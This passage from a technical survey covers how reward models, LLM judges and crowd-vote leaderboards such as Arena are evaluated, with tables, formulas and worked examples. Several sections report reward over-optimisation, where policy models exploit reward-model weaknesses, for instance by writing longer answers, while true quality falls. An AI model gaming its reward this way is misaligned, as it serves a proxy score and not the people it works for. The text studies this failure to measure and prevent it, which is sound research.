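| Votes | Accuracy | Share of individual votes predicted |
| Votes | Row-wise Pearson | Match with each model's win rates against the others |
| Votes | Separability | How many pairs of models the scorer can tell apart with confidence |
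| Votes | Confidence agreement | How often its confident orderings match those from votes |
| Votes | Spearman and Kendall (two metrics) | Match with the overall ranking of the 20 models |
| Votes | Brier score | Error in predicted probabilities, including overconfidence |
| Correctness | Accuracy | Share of right–wrong pairs ordered properly |
| Correctness | Area under the curve | How well scores separate right answers from wrong ones |
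| Correctness | Maximum score | Best result at any number of samples up to 32 |
| Correctness | End score | Result with all 32 samples |
| Correctness | Error | Squared gap between the chosen answer and the best available |

For the training test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each scored all the answers. For each reward model, the highest-scoring answer to a prompt became the chosen answer, and another, drawn by rank, became the rejected one. The team trained a copy of the Llama model on each set of pairs with DPO and put the nine copies on Arena under neutral names. In six days, users cast 12,190 votes in battles among these models and three unaltered Llama models.

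| Reward model used in training | Accuracy on correctness pairs | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| *None (the starting model)* | – | *1178* |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63% | 1173 |
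| Nemotron-340B | 61% | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement that users noticed, although the team had chosen popular models with high RewardBench scores. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, came last. The gap between first and last place is 44 points, so the best copy would beat the worst in about 56% of battles.

Accuracy on individual votes was the best predictor of the final ranking. The Spearman and Kendall metrics had almost no predictive value, and Frick and colleagues suggest that these metrics are too coarse. A reward model can put 20 language models in the right order by averaging over thousands of prompts but still misjudge many single answers, and training depends on single answers. On the correctness part, accuracy and the area under the curve predicted best, and mathematics was the most useful subject.

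A reward model's performance on its weakest prompt categories also predicted the ranking better than its average performance did. This makes sense if the policy model exploits whatever weakness it finds during training. When the team adjusted the Arena scores for style, the vote metrics predicted the ranking slightly less well, while the correctness metrics predicted it as well as before.

The headline correlation for PPE is 0.77, but with only nine reward models, its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The correlation between the table's two columns is about 0.6, with an interval that includes zero. The headline figure is also likely to be too high, because it comes from a search over many metrics and categories. Frick and colleagues also note that they tested only one starting model and only DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers. The maximum, end-score and error metrics might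 matter more in PPO, where the policy model keeps producing new answers.

### A correlation from six reward models

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) did the same for personal preferences in *Personalized RewardBench*. Their benchmark has 2,830 pairs of answers that people rated as similar in general quality. In each pair, the chosen answer meets the needs of one particular user, and the rejected answer is designed not to. Gemini-3-Flash, the best scorer they tested, got no higher than 75.9% in any of the three subject areas.

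To check whether benchmark scores predict results in use, the team tested six reward models with a very small policy model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Each reward model chose among 16 answers in one experiment and provided the reward for PPO in another. A larger Qwen model then graded the answers against each user's requirements.

| Reward model | Average accuracy | Benchmark rank | Best-of-16 rank | PPO rank |
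|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 6 | 2 | 2 |

With no ties, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. For best-of-16, the squared differences add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/210, or 0.26. For PPO they add up to 22, and ρ is 0.37. Two earlier sets of personalised preferences did worse, both with 0.09 for best-of-16 and with 0.03 and 0.14 for PPO.

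These figures are too imprecise to support a strong conclusion. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. One model, InternLM2 1.8B, accounts for most of the disagreement, since it came last on the benchmark and second in use. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. We have no good reason to exclude it, but a result that depends this much on one model could easily change with a different set of six.

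Ma and colleagues defend the rankings by noting that each accuracy rests on about 1,000 pairs per subject and has a margin of error of about 3 points. That margin reflects the choice of test items but leaves out the uncertainty from having only six reward models. The comparison with rival benchmarks also favors the new benchmark, because the outcome measure uses the same users' requirements as the new benchmark does.

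The PPO runs were also unstable. The policy model trained with InternLM2 20B ended with an average grade of 0.08, below the untrained model's 0.14, while the one trained with InternLM2 7B reached 0.33. Training with the 7B model also gave better results in the PPE experiment, which used a different policy model and training method, so size seems to be a poor guide to how useful a reward model will be.

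### Judges in selection, search and revision

LLM judges can choose between finished answers, compare half-finished ones and explain what is wrong with an answer. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces JETTS, a benchmark that measures whether these abilities improve answers. The paper tests ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on answers from eight language models to problems in mathematics, coding and instruction following.

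In the reranking task, a judge chooses among ten answers. One of them is the greedy answer, which the model produces by taking the most likely token at each step. It costs almost nothing to get and is often better than a random sample, so a judge is useful only if its choices beat it. JETTS therefore measures

helpfulness = (judge's result − greedy result) / (best possible result − greedy result).

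Suppose the greedy answer is right on 60% of problems, and at least one of the ten answers is right on 80%. A judge whose choices are right 62% of the time has a helpfulness of 2/20, or 0.10. A negative value means the developer would do better without the judge.

In the search task, the judge compares ten partial solutions after each line, and the program keeps the best five and continues each in two ways. In the revision task, the judge criticises an answer and the language model may rewrite it up to nine times. The measure for revision is a ratio, and a value below 1 means that revision did worse than the better of two simpler methods, reranking or using the greedy answer.

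| Scorer | Reranking | Search | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.941 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 | 0.951 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 0.046 | – |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 | – |
| Best outcome reward model | 0.113 | – | – |
| Process reward model (7B) | – | 0.195 | – |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 | – |

On average across tasks, the two large judges were better than the reward models at reranking, but most of the smaller judges barely matched the greedy answer or did worse. Judges helped most with instruction following and less with mathematics, and they usually made coding results worse. In mathematics, no judge reliably beat a simple majority vote on the final answer.

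Comparing every pair among ten answers takes 45 judgments, while a reward model needs only ten scores. Asking the judge to grade each answer separately takes fewer judgments than comparing pairs, but it worked less well because answers often tied for the top grade.

A process reward model with 7 billion parameters guided search better than judges ten times its size, perhaps because few judges are trained on unfinished answers. Revising answers in response to criticism did not help, whichever judge wrote the criticism. Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 revisions and found that judges had praised wrong answers for being easy to follow and criticised correct answers over small points of style.

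JETTS also shows how a benchmark can understate the difference between two judges. Skywork-Critic 8B scores only about 4 points below the 70B version on RewardBench, but its helpfulness in reranking is less than a quarter of the larger model's. In JETTS, as in JudgeBench, all the answers to a prompt come from one model, so style is a weaker clue to which answer is better than it is in RewardBench. However, the judges in this study date from 2024, and newer verifiers such as the one in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* have produced much larger gains.

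### Equal accuracy, different policy models

Several experiments have tested whether scorers with the same accuracy give the same results. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from one Llama model, each on data with a different share of the preference labels reversed. They treated each reward model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect copies of it. For each of the 90 combinations, they compared the true gain from optimising the copy with the gain from optimising the standard.

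The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy therefore helped predict the result, but copies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policy models.

A simple model of error shows what one would expect if accuracy were enough. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent random noise, and both follow a normal distribution. If a is the pairwise accuracy, then

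share of the apparent gain that is real = sin²(π(a − ½)).

If a reward model's errors were just random noise, about a fifth of the rise in score would reflect better answers at 65% accuracy, half at 75%, and nine tenths at 90%. Two reward models with the same accuracy would always do equally well, and more optimisation would never make the answers worse. Wen and colleagues found cases far from this relationship, so the errors of real reward models are not just random noise. When they used one reward model as the standard, true quality hardly ever fell as optimisation increased, but when they used another, it fell for almost every copy.

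The choice of test pairs also affected how well accuracy predicted results. The most useful pairs for best-of-N sampling contained a middling answer and a poor one, while those for PPO contained a very good answer and a middling one, probably because PPO changes the policy model more and good answers become common. Testing five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlations slightly, from about 0.64 to between 0.65 and 0.69 on most measures.

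In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. They used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests of mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

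The team traced the difference to the judges' reasons. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but its stated reason is that the sympathetic reply has a bulleted list. This verdict counts as correct on a benchmark, but training on it teaches the policy model to write lists.

Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote a reference explanation for each benchmark item and checked whether the judges' explanations agreed with it. On pairs from RewardBench 2, RRM-32B gave an unsound reason for 36.7% of its correct verdicts, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. Across the judges used for training, ordinary accuracy correlated with the results of that training at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark, while the share of items with both the right verdict and a sound reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

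This measure is promising, but the evidence for it comes from about seven judges, several of which the team built. It also depends on one model's judgment of what the right reason is, and it can't be used for scalar reward models, which give no reasons.

### Why a cautious scorer can be a slow teacher

Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores. That gap doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, where only the order counts, but it does affect policy-gradient methods such as PPO. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers a policy model tends to write, true quality rises slowly during training, however accurate the reward model is.

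In this invented example, the policy model writes each of three answers a third of the time.

| Answer | True quality | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Worst | 0.0 | 0.49 | 0.1 |

Scorer A orders all three pairs correctly. Scorer B gets one wrong, because it puts the worst answer above the middling one. In the simplest version of policy-gradient training, each step changes an answer's logit, the number that determines its probability, by an amount proportional to

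p × (r − r̄),

where p is the answer's current probability, r its score and r̄ the average score. For the best answer, this is ⅓ × 0.01 = 0.003 with scorer A and ⅓ × 0.63 = 0.21 with scorer B. Taking all three answers into account, true quality at first rises 45 times as fast with the less accurate scorer.

Multiplying all of scorer A's scores by 50 would solve the problem here, but it would not help with a reward model that spreads its scores widely on some prompts and hardly at all on others, because the wide spreads would grow too.

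The spread of a reward model's scores also depends on the policy model. A reward model may separate one policy model's answers clearly but give another's almost the same score, so the best reward model for training one policy model may be a poor choice for another. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues saw results fall when the reward model and policy model had different origins. A benchmark that gives each reward model a single score cannot capture this dependence on the policy model.

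Some mistakes may be harmless or even useful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) criticises ranking accuracy for treating every disagreement with the true reward as harmful, when errors vary in how they affect training. In the example, scorer B's mistake does little harm because the best answer still gets by far the highest score.

### Over-optimisation

The most serious problem with accuracy is that a benchmark tests a reward model on ordinary answers, while optimisation searches for unusual ones that score highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this search intensifies. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimised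 against the proxies and used the gold model to measure true quality.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the new policy gives every answer the same probability as the original and grows as the two move apart. For best-of-N sampling, it is log N − (N − 1)/N, with natural logarithms. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows

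best-of-N sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d),

where α describes the early gain and β how strongly over-optimisation cuts into it. Both depend on the reward model and its training data. For best-of-N sampling, quality peaks at d = α/(2β). The table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Samples (N) | KL divergence | True quality gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
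| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

With these values, choosing the answer the proxy scores highest out of 60,000 is hardly better than choosing it out of four, although the proxy's score keeps rising. When answers are picked at random from the accepted ones, as in the previous section, the benefit of extra samples levels off. Here quality falls, because more samples make it easier to find answers that the reward model scores far too high.

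The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the results of a later experiment with 60,000 well. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks and less over-optimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Larger policy models gained less from optimisation, but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

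In these experiments, penalising the policy model for drifting from its starting point, as in InstructGPT, did not change true quality at a given KL divergence. The penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods also over-optimise, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fits their results. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), three reward models chose among up to 405 answers. The model trained with the standard Bradley–Terry loss scored its own choices higher than the other two scored theirs, but the gold model scored those same choices lowest.

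A reward model that does well in best-of-N sampling can still make the policy model worse in PPO. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports three reward models that performed about equally well in best-of-N sampling, but two of them soon made the policy model worse in PPO. This fits the RewardBench 2 results, where benchmark scores predicted performance in best-of-N sampling much better than performance in PPO.

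Within one series of reward models, a larger model can give better results. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy model trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable, and accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3% higher. *Nemotron-Cascade* describes RewardBench as a useful proxy but reports that a higher score on it did not always lead to a better policy model.

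Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K).

They proved upper and lower bounds of this form for a simplified model of the problem. They then tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

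The allowed KL divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons doubles that logarithm, which raises the limit on the gain by a factor of √2, or about 41%. Allowing more divergence without more data brings no further gain at best, and may lead to over-optimisation.

In all these experiments, the researchers could use the gold model at any point to see where quality peaked. A developer training on real preferences has no gold model, and the reward model's score keeps rising after the peak. The developer can detect the decline by having people judge the policy model's answers during training, or by scoring the answers with a test that played no part in the reward.

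## Collecting pairwise votes from people

Human judgments can reveal when a policy model has become worse, but careful judgments take time. When Chiang and colleagues had graduate students compare chatbot answers and check the facts, each pair took three to five minutes. Arena has collected 82 million votes by offering visitors free access to language models. At the graduate students' speed, that many comparisons would take more than four million hours.

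### How Arena grew

Chatbot Arena began in April 2023 as a project of LMSYS, a research collective that also built the chatbot Vicuna. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. LMSYS moved it to its own website in September 2024 to give it more independence, according to the group's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). It became a company in April 2025, as Constantin reports, and soon raised $100 million in seed funding.

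Arena had 5 million monthly users in 150 countries when the company shortened its name in early 2026. By the middle of that year, its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that it had over 10 million monthly visitors, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. That is one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because many users talk to a single model and never see a second answer.

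### One battle, from prompt to counted vote

A visitor to Arena's battle mode might ask how many days there are from 1 March to 1 May. Arena picks two models and shows their answers side by side, without naming the models. The visitor can vote for either answer, declare a tie, mark both as bad, or leave without voting.

A visitor who can't decide can ask a follow-up question. The same two models keep answering until the visitor votes, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains. The website then names both models and picks a new pair for the next prompt. In the 2024 data, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so at least 70% of the votes were based on a single pair of answers.

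Hiding the names keeps a model's reputation from influencing the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the ranking. Votes from side-by-side mode, where users choose both models, don't count either. Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from anonymous battles that it inserts into ordinary chats.

Arena asks only for an overall preference, so a vote doesn't show which quality decided it. In *HUMAINE*, a study by the recruitment company Prolific, participants readily picked an overall winner but often declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety.

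Arena excludes some votes from its ranking. In 2024, a keyword filter removed conversations that mentioned a model or its maker, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 3% of requests as unsafe. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) documents the newer filters.

| Filter | What it removes | Share of votes | Added or strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Extra copies of the most common prompts | About 10% | July 2025 |
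| Leaked identities | Conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering | Under 4% | July 2025 |
| Misplaced requests | Requests for images in the text arena | Not given | September 2025 |
| Anomalous voters | Votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns | Not given | September 2025 |
| Self-battles | Battles with the same model on both sides | Very small | October 2025 |

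The duplicate filter counts how often each prompt appears and keeps only a limited number of battles for the most frequent 0.5% of prompts. Without this filter, a thousand visitors typing "hi" would affect the ranking as much as a thousand different questions. LMArena wrote in 2025 that about 70% of each month's prompts were fresh. The other 30% evidently were not, so LMArena's conclusion that no model could predict which prompts it would get is too strong.

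A language model searches for prompts that could reveal a model's identity, such as "What is your name?" This catches direct attempts to identify a model, but not a voter who recognises its writing style.

The changelog doesn't explain how the filter for anomalous voters works, but Chiang and colleagues published one such test in 2024. It compares each vote with earlier votes on the same two models. Call the models 1 and 2. If n people have already voted on this pair and k of them chose model 2, a new vote for model 2 gets the p-value

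p = (k + 1)/(n + 1),

and a vote for model 1 gets p = 1. A small p means that the choice was unusual. After j votes, the test combines the voter's p-values into

M = −2(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pⱼ)

and flags the voter if M is above a threshold taken from the chi-squared distribution with 2j degrees of freedom. The program checks at five random points in a user's first 100 votes, so that nobody can plan around the checks.

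If 9 of 99 earlier voters chose model 2, another vote for it has p = 0.1 and adds 4.6 to M. Someone who makes equally unpopular choices in eight of ten battles reaches 36.8, just above the threshold of 35.0 at the stricter of the two settings the team tried. But someone who clicks at random on pairs this lopsided makes such choices only half the time, so M would average 230 after 100 votes, below the threshold of 243. The test is therefore better at catching people who consistently back the weaker model than people who click at random.

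The team tested the method for flagging bad voters on 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless and on 25 ordinary users. The stricter setting flagged 13 of the first group and one of the second. The looser setting flagged 21 of the first group but also eight of the second, almost a third of the ordinary users.

### Who writes the prompts

People who vote on Arena normally wrote the prompt themselves, so they know what the answer was for. Video was an exception for a while because Arena ran those battles on the chat service Discord, where other members could also vote. Since March 2026, only the prompt's author can vote on a video.

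Nobody selects or pays the people who write the prompts. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models, and warned that prompts from a chat website may not resemble those in business software or specialised fields. The prompts were still varied. A program sorted them into 600 topics, from poetry to medical questions, and the largest topic held only 1% of them. English accounted for 77% of conversations and Chinese for 5%.

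The mix of topics affects the ranking because some topics separate models much better than others. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts per topic, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% of those on film recommendations. If visitors asked about these two topics equally often, GPT-4 would win 75% of its battles. If nine in ten asked about films, it would win 58%.

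A platform that recruits its participants can control this mix by setting how many people of each age or profession take part, which makes it possible to compare groups. But recruitment costs money, and people who are asked to write prompts may not write the ones they would use on their own. Experts can catch mistakes that other voters miss, but there are few of them in any one field.

### Which pairs voters see

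With 50 models there are 1,225 possible pairs, and the platform has to decide which to show. Chiang and colleagues proposed an active sampling rule that favors the pairs about which another vote would reveal most. If a pair has had n battles and v is the estimated variance of its result, the rule shows that pair with a probability proportional to

√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1)).

This is roughly how much one more vote would shrink the margin of error. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 battles is about eight times as likely to appear as one with 400.

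The team tested the rule in a simulation with votes generated from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. Estimating the win rate of every pair to a given precision took 6,800 votes with random sampling and 4,400 with active sampling, so random sampling needed 54% more. Estimating the models' scores took 17,200 votes with random sampling and 16,400 with active sampling, a difference of 5%. The saving is much smaller for scores because every vote involving a model helps to estimate its strength, whichever model it is compared with. A leaderboard publishes scores, so choosing pairs at random requires only slightly more votes.

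Arena had already concentrated votes on models of similar strength before this test. Among twelve models in the 2024 data, each pair had between 30 and 3,053 battles.

By 2025, LMArena was showing new models more often to collect votes on them quickly, and top-ranked models more often because visitors wanted to use them. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, describes sampling of public models as typically uniform, with adjustments such as extra battles for new and leading models. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased model.

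A later, undated version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the 20% rule but no longer mentions extra battles for new and leading models. It still allows adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience", so Arena may still give those models extra battles. In both versions, Arena promises to reweight the votes so that uneven sampling doesn't bias the scores. Critics dispute whether the sampling is fair to all developers.

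### When a model joins the leaderboard

Arena ranks only models that the public can use, through downloadable weights, a programming interface or a consumer service. Unlike the April policy, the later one requires global access and limits the list to "first-party foundation models", which presumably excludes repackaged versions of other companies' models. It also drops a line that let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message.

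Arena lists a public model on the leaderboard once its score from battles is stable, after at least 1,000 votes and typically more. Developers can't withdraw a public model once testing has begun, even if it is doing badly.

A thousand votes give only a rough score. If a model wins half its battles, the margin of error on its win rate is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or about 3 percentage points. That corresponds to about 22 points of Arena score, even if the strengths of all its opponents are known exactly. By comparison, Claude Fable 5 had a margin of 5 points with 27,189 votes. A new model with the minimum number of votes could easily appear several places too high or too low.

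Developers can also test unreleased models under code names. Arena sends them the results privately once a model has at least 1,000 votes, and they may withdraw the model before then. If the developer later releases the model, Arena marks its score "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in. Arena introduced this label in September 2025 because the prompts and votes a model attracts may change after its launch.

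A model that is about to come out can get a preliminary score on Arena faster if its developer publicly promises to release it within two weeks and confirms in writing that the released version will be identical to the one tested. If the developer misses the deadline or releases a different version, Arena removes the model until it can be tested again. Arena also removes models whose developers withdraw access within 30 days.

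### What happens when the prompts are narrowed

Arena also publishes rankings for particular kinds of prompt. For the Hard category, Arena had a Llama model check more than a million prompts against seven criteria, such as specificity, complexity and domain knowledge. A prompt counts as hard if it meets at least six, and about a third of all prompts do, according to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*. The model only labels the prompts, and people still vote on which answers win.

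In November 2025, the company added a much smaller Expert set, with 5.5% of prompts. A program picks them for depth of reasoning and specificity. "Expert" describes the prompt, and nobody checks its writer's qualifications. Almost a third of these prompts are not in the Hard category, so Expert is more than a stricter version of Hard. The same release introduced eight occupational rankings, including ones for law and government, medicine, and mathematics.

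Automatic sorting can put prompts in the wrong category. In October 2025, Arena found that its Coding category included prompts that only looked like code, such as text with Markdown formatting. It removed these prompts and recalculated the ranking from the old votes.

Narrower categories can separate models that score about the same overall. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which uses data from 1 December 2025, Grok 4.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 1465 to 1460 on all prompts, but Opus led by 1545 to 1440 on Expert prompts. The overall scores imply that Opus would win 49% of battles against Grok, and the Expert scores imply 65%.

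Each category contains only some of a model's votes, so its margin of error is larger. If a category contains a share q of the votes, the margin grows by a factor of about 1/√q. The table applies this factor to Claude Fable 5, assuming that its votes followed the usual mix of prompts.

| Category | Share of prompts | Votes | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 100% | 27,189 | ±5 |
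| Hard | About 33% | About 9,000 | ±9 |
| Expert | 5.5% | About 1,500 | ±21 |

The gap between two models has to be about four times as large on Expert prompts as it is overall to be equally clear. The gap between Opus and Grok is easily large enough, but LMArena chose that pair as an illustration, and most models' scores change much less. On Expert prompts, the median model that reasons at length before answering gained 15 points, while the median among other models was a loss of 9. The pattern across 139 models is more trustworthy than the change in any one of them, because 15 points is less than the margin of error for a single model with 1,500 Expert votes.

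Harder prompts may not fully explain the gap, because people who write expert prompts may also want different things from an answer, such as less explanation of the basics. This makes the Expert ranking more useful to a buyer with similar needs, but the ranking doesn't show on its own that one model is better at difficult tasks.

### Platforms that choose differently

Three other platforms use pairwise votes but recruit different voters or collect different prompts.

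| Platform | Voters | Prompts | Votes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Self-selected visitors | Anything | Over 82 million by mid-2026 | Running in November 2026 |
| SciArena | Researchers | Questions about scientific literature | About 13,000 at launch | Public since July 2025 |
| SEAL Showdown | Users of Scale's chat service | Their everyday requests | Over 100,000 by January 2026 | Running in January 2026 |
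| compar:IA | The French-speaking public | Anything, mostly in French | About 250,000 by February 2026 | Running in February 2026 |

Researchers at Yale, New York University and the Allen Institute for AI built SciArena because answering a question about the scientific literature takes knowledge that most visitors to a chat website lack. The system finds relevant papers and gives them to two models, which each write an answer with citations. It then puts both answers into the same plain format, which removes some differences in style before anyone votes.

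At SciArena's launch, 102 researchers had cast 13,204 votes, an average of about 129 each, compared with fewer than three each for Arena's voters in the 2024 data. SciArena's voters are better able to notice when an answer misinterprets a paper, but each voter's taste affects the ranking much more. SciArena's margins of error will also be too small if they are calculated as if one person's 129 votes were independent.

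Scale, a company that sells training data and evaluations, runs SEAL Showdown. Its users chat as usual, and the service occasionally shows them two answers instead of one. A single conversation can include several comparisons and model changes, according to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*. The votes therefore come from people in the middle of a task, whereas Arena's battle mode attracts people who want to compare models.

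Showdown's ranking adjusts for the length, formatting and loading time of answers. Adjusting for loading time makes sense for comparing the quality of answers, but a buyer who needs quick replies may want speed to count. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat ranked first and Claude Opus 4.1 second.

Scale also knows its users' professions, which Arena has to guess from the prompts. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 580,000 prompts and 100,000 battles, and found that people in science and engineering mainly wanted help solving problems, while lawyers often wanted help with drafting. Profession also affected which models people preferred, so a law firm may learn more from other lawyers' votes than from an overall ranking.

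France's culture ministry launched compar:IA in October 2024, mainly to collect prompts and preferences in French, which are scarce in public datasets. Anyone can use it without an account, and after each vote it shows the models' names and an estimate of the energy each answer used. About 89% of its data is in French. In Arena's 2024 data, French made up less than 2% of conversations, or fewer than 5,000 of the 240,000 votes. Although compar:IA is the smaller platform, by February 2026 it had collected about 50 times as much evidence of French speakers' preferences as Arena had two years earlier.

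## Turning votes into a ranking

The simplest way to turn votes into a ranking is to sort the models by the share of battles they win. This works when every model meets the same opponents. In *DashArena* (2026), a test of models that build data dashboards, an LLM judge compared eight models with one another on 120 tasks, and average win rates gave the same order as a Bradley–Terry fit. On Arena, models meet different opponents, so a model that has mostly met weak rivals can win 60% of its battles and still be worse than one that wins half its battles against the leaders. Arena therefore estimates the strengths of all the models together, which takes each opponent's strength into account.

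### Fitting strengths to votes

The fit uses the Bradley–Terry formula with one strength per language model. Each battle becomes a row of data with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. If the strengths are β, the predicted chance that the left model wins is

p = σ(β_left − β_right),

and a logistic regression finds the strengths that give the lowest average loss, calculated in the same way as for a reward model.

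Only the differences between strengths affect the predictions, so the operators have to hold one model's score constant. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the leaderboard in which Mixtral 8x7B Instruct always has 1,114 points.

Arena then rescales the strengths to look like chess ratings. Its code, which *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reprints, uses a scale of 400 and a base of 10. If one model has d more points than another, its chance of winning a battle between them is

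1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

| Gap in points | Chance that the higher model wins |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% |
| 18 | 52.6% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

In the week to 6 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 was first on the leaderboard with 1507 points and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was twelfth with 1489, according to IT之家. Despite the eleven-place gap, the formula gives Fable 5 only a 52.6% chance of winning a battle against Kimi K3.

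The fit can also compare models that were never paired in a battle. Suppose voters prefer A to B in 60 of 100 battles, and B to C in 60 of 100. The odds in each case are 1.5 to 1, which corresponds to a gap of about 70.4 points, so A is about 141 points above C. The odds multiply to 2.25 to 1, so the fit predicts that voters would prefer A to C 69% of the time.

### When the votes do not fit one number per model

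Now suppose voters also compare A and C, and their 100 votes split evenly. No set of three strengths can match all three results, so the fitted strengths only approximate them.

| Pair | Actual result | Fit without A–C votes | Fit with A–C votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 60% | 53% |
| B against C | 60% | 60% | 53% |
| A against C | 50% | 69% | 57% |

The new fit still matches each model's total wins (110 for A, 100 for B and 90 for C), but its predicted win rate for every pair is off by about 7 percentage points. The votes between A and C have also lowered A's predicted chance of beating B, although the votes between A and B are unchanged. If one number per model were enough to describe the voters' preferences, a mismatch at least this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

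The fit assumes that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024, *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*). The even split between A and C breaks this rule. A full cycle, as in the earlier example of circular preferences, breaks it more severely.

Such patterns can arise when models have different strengths. For example, A might write better code than B, B might write better stories than C, and C might give better medical answers than A. With more votes of the same kind, we could estimate the compromise more precisely, but it wouldn't fit the votes any better. Separate rankings for each type of prompt can help, but only if preferences within each type are consistent.

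### Why Arena stopped using Elo

Arena first ranked models with Elo, the system used for chess. Elo updates both ratings after each game by the rule

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result),

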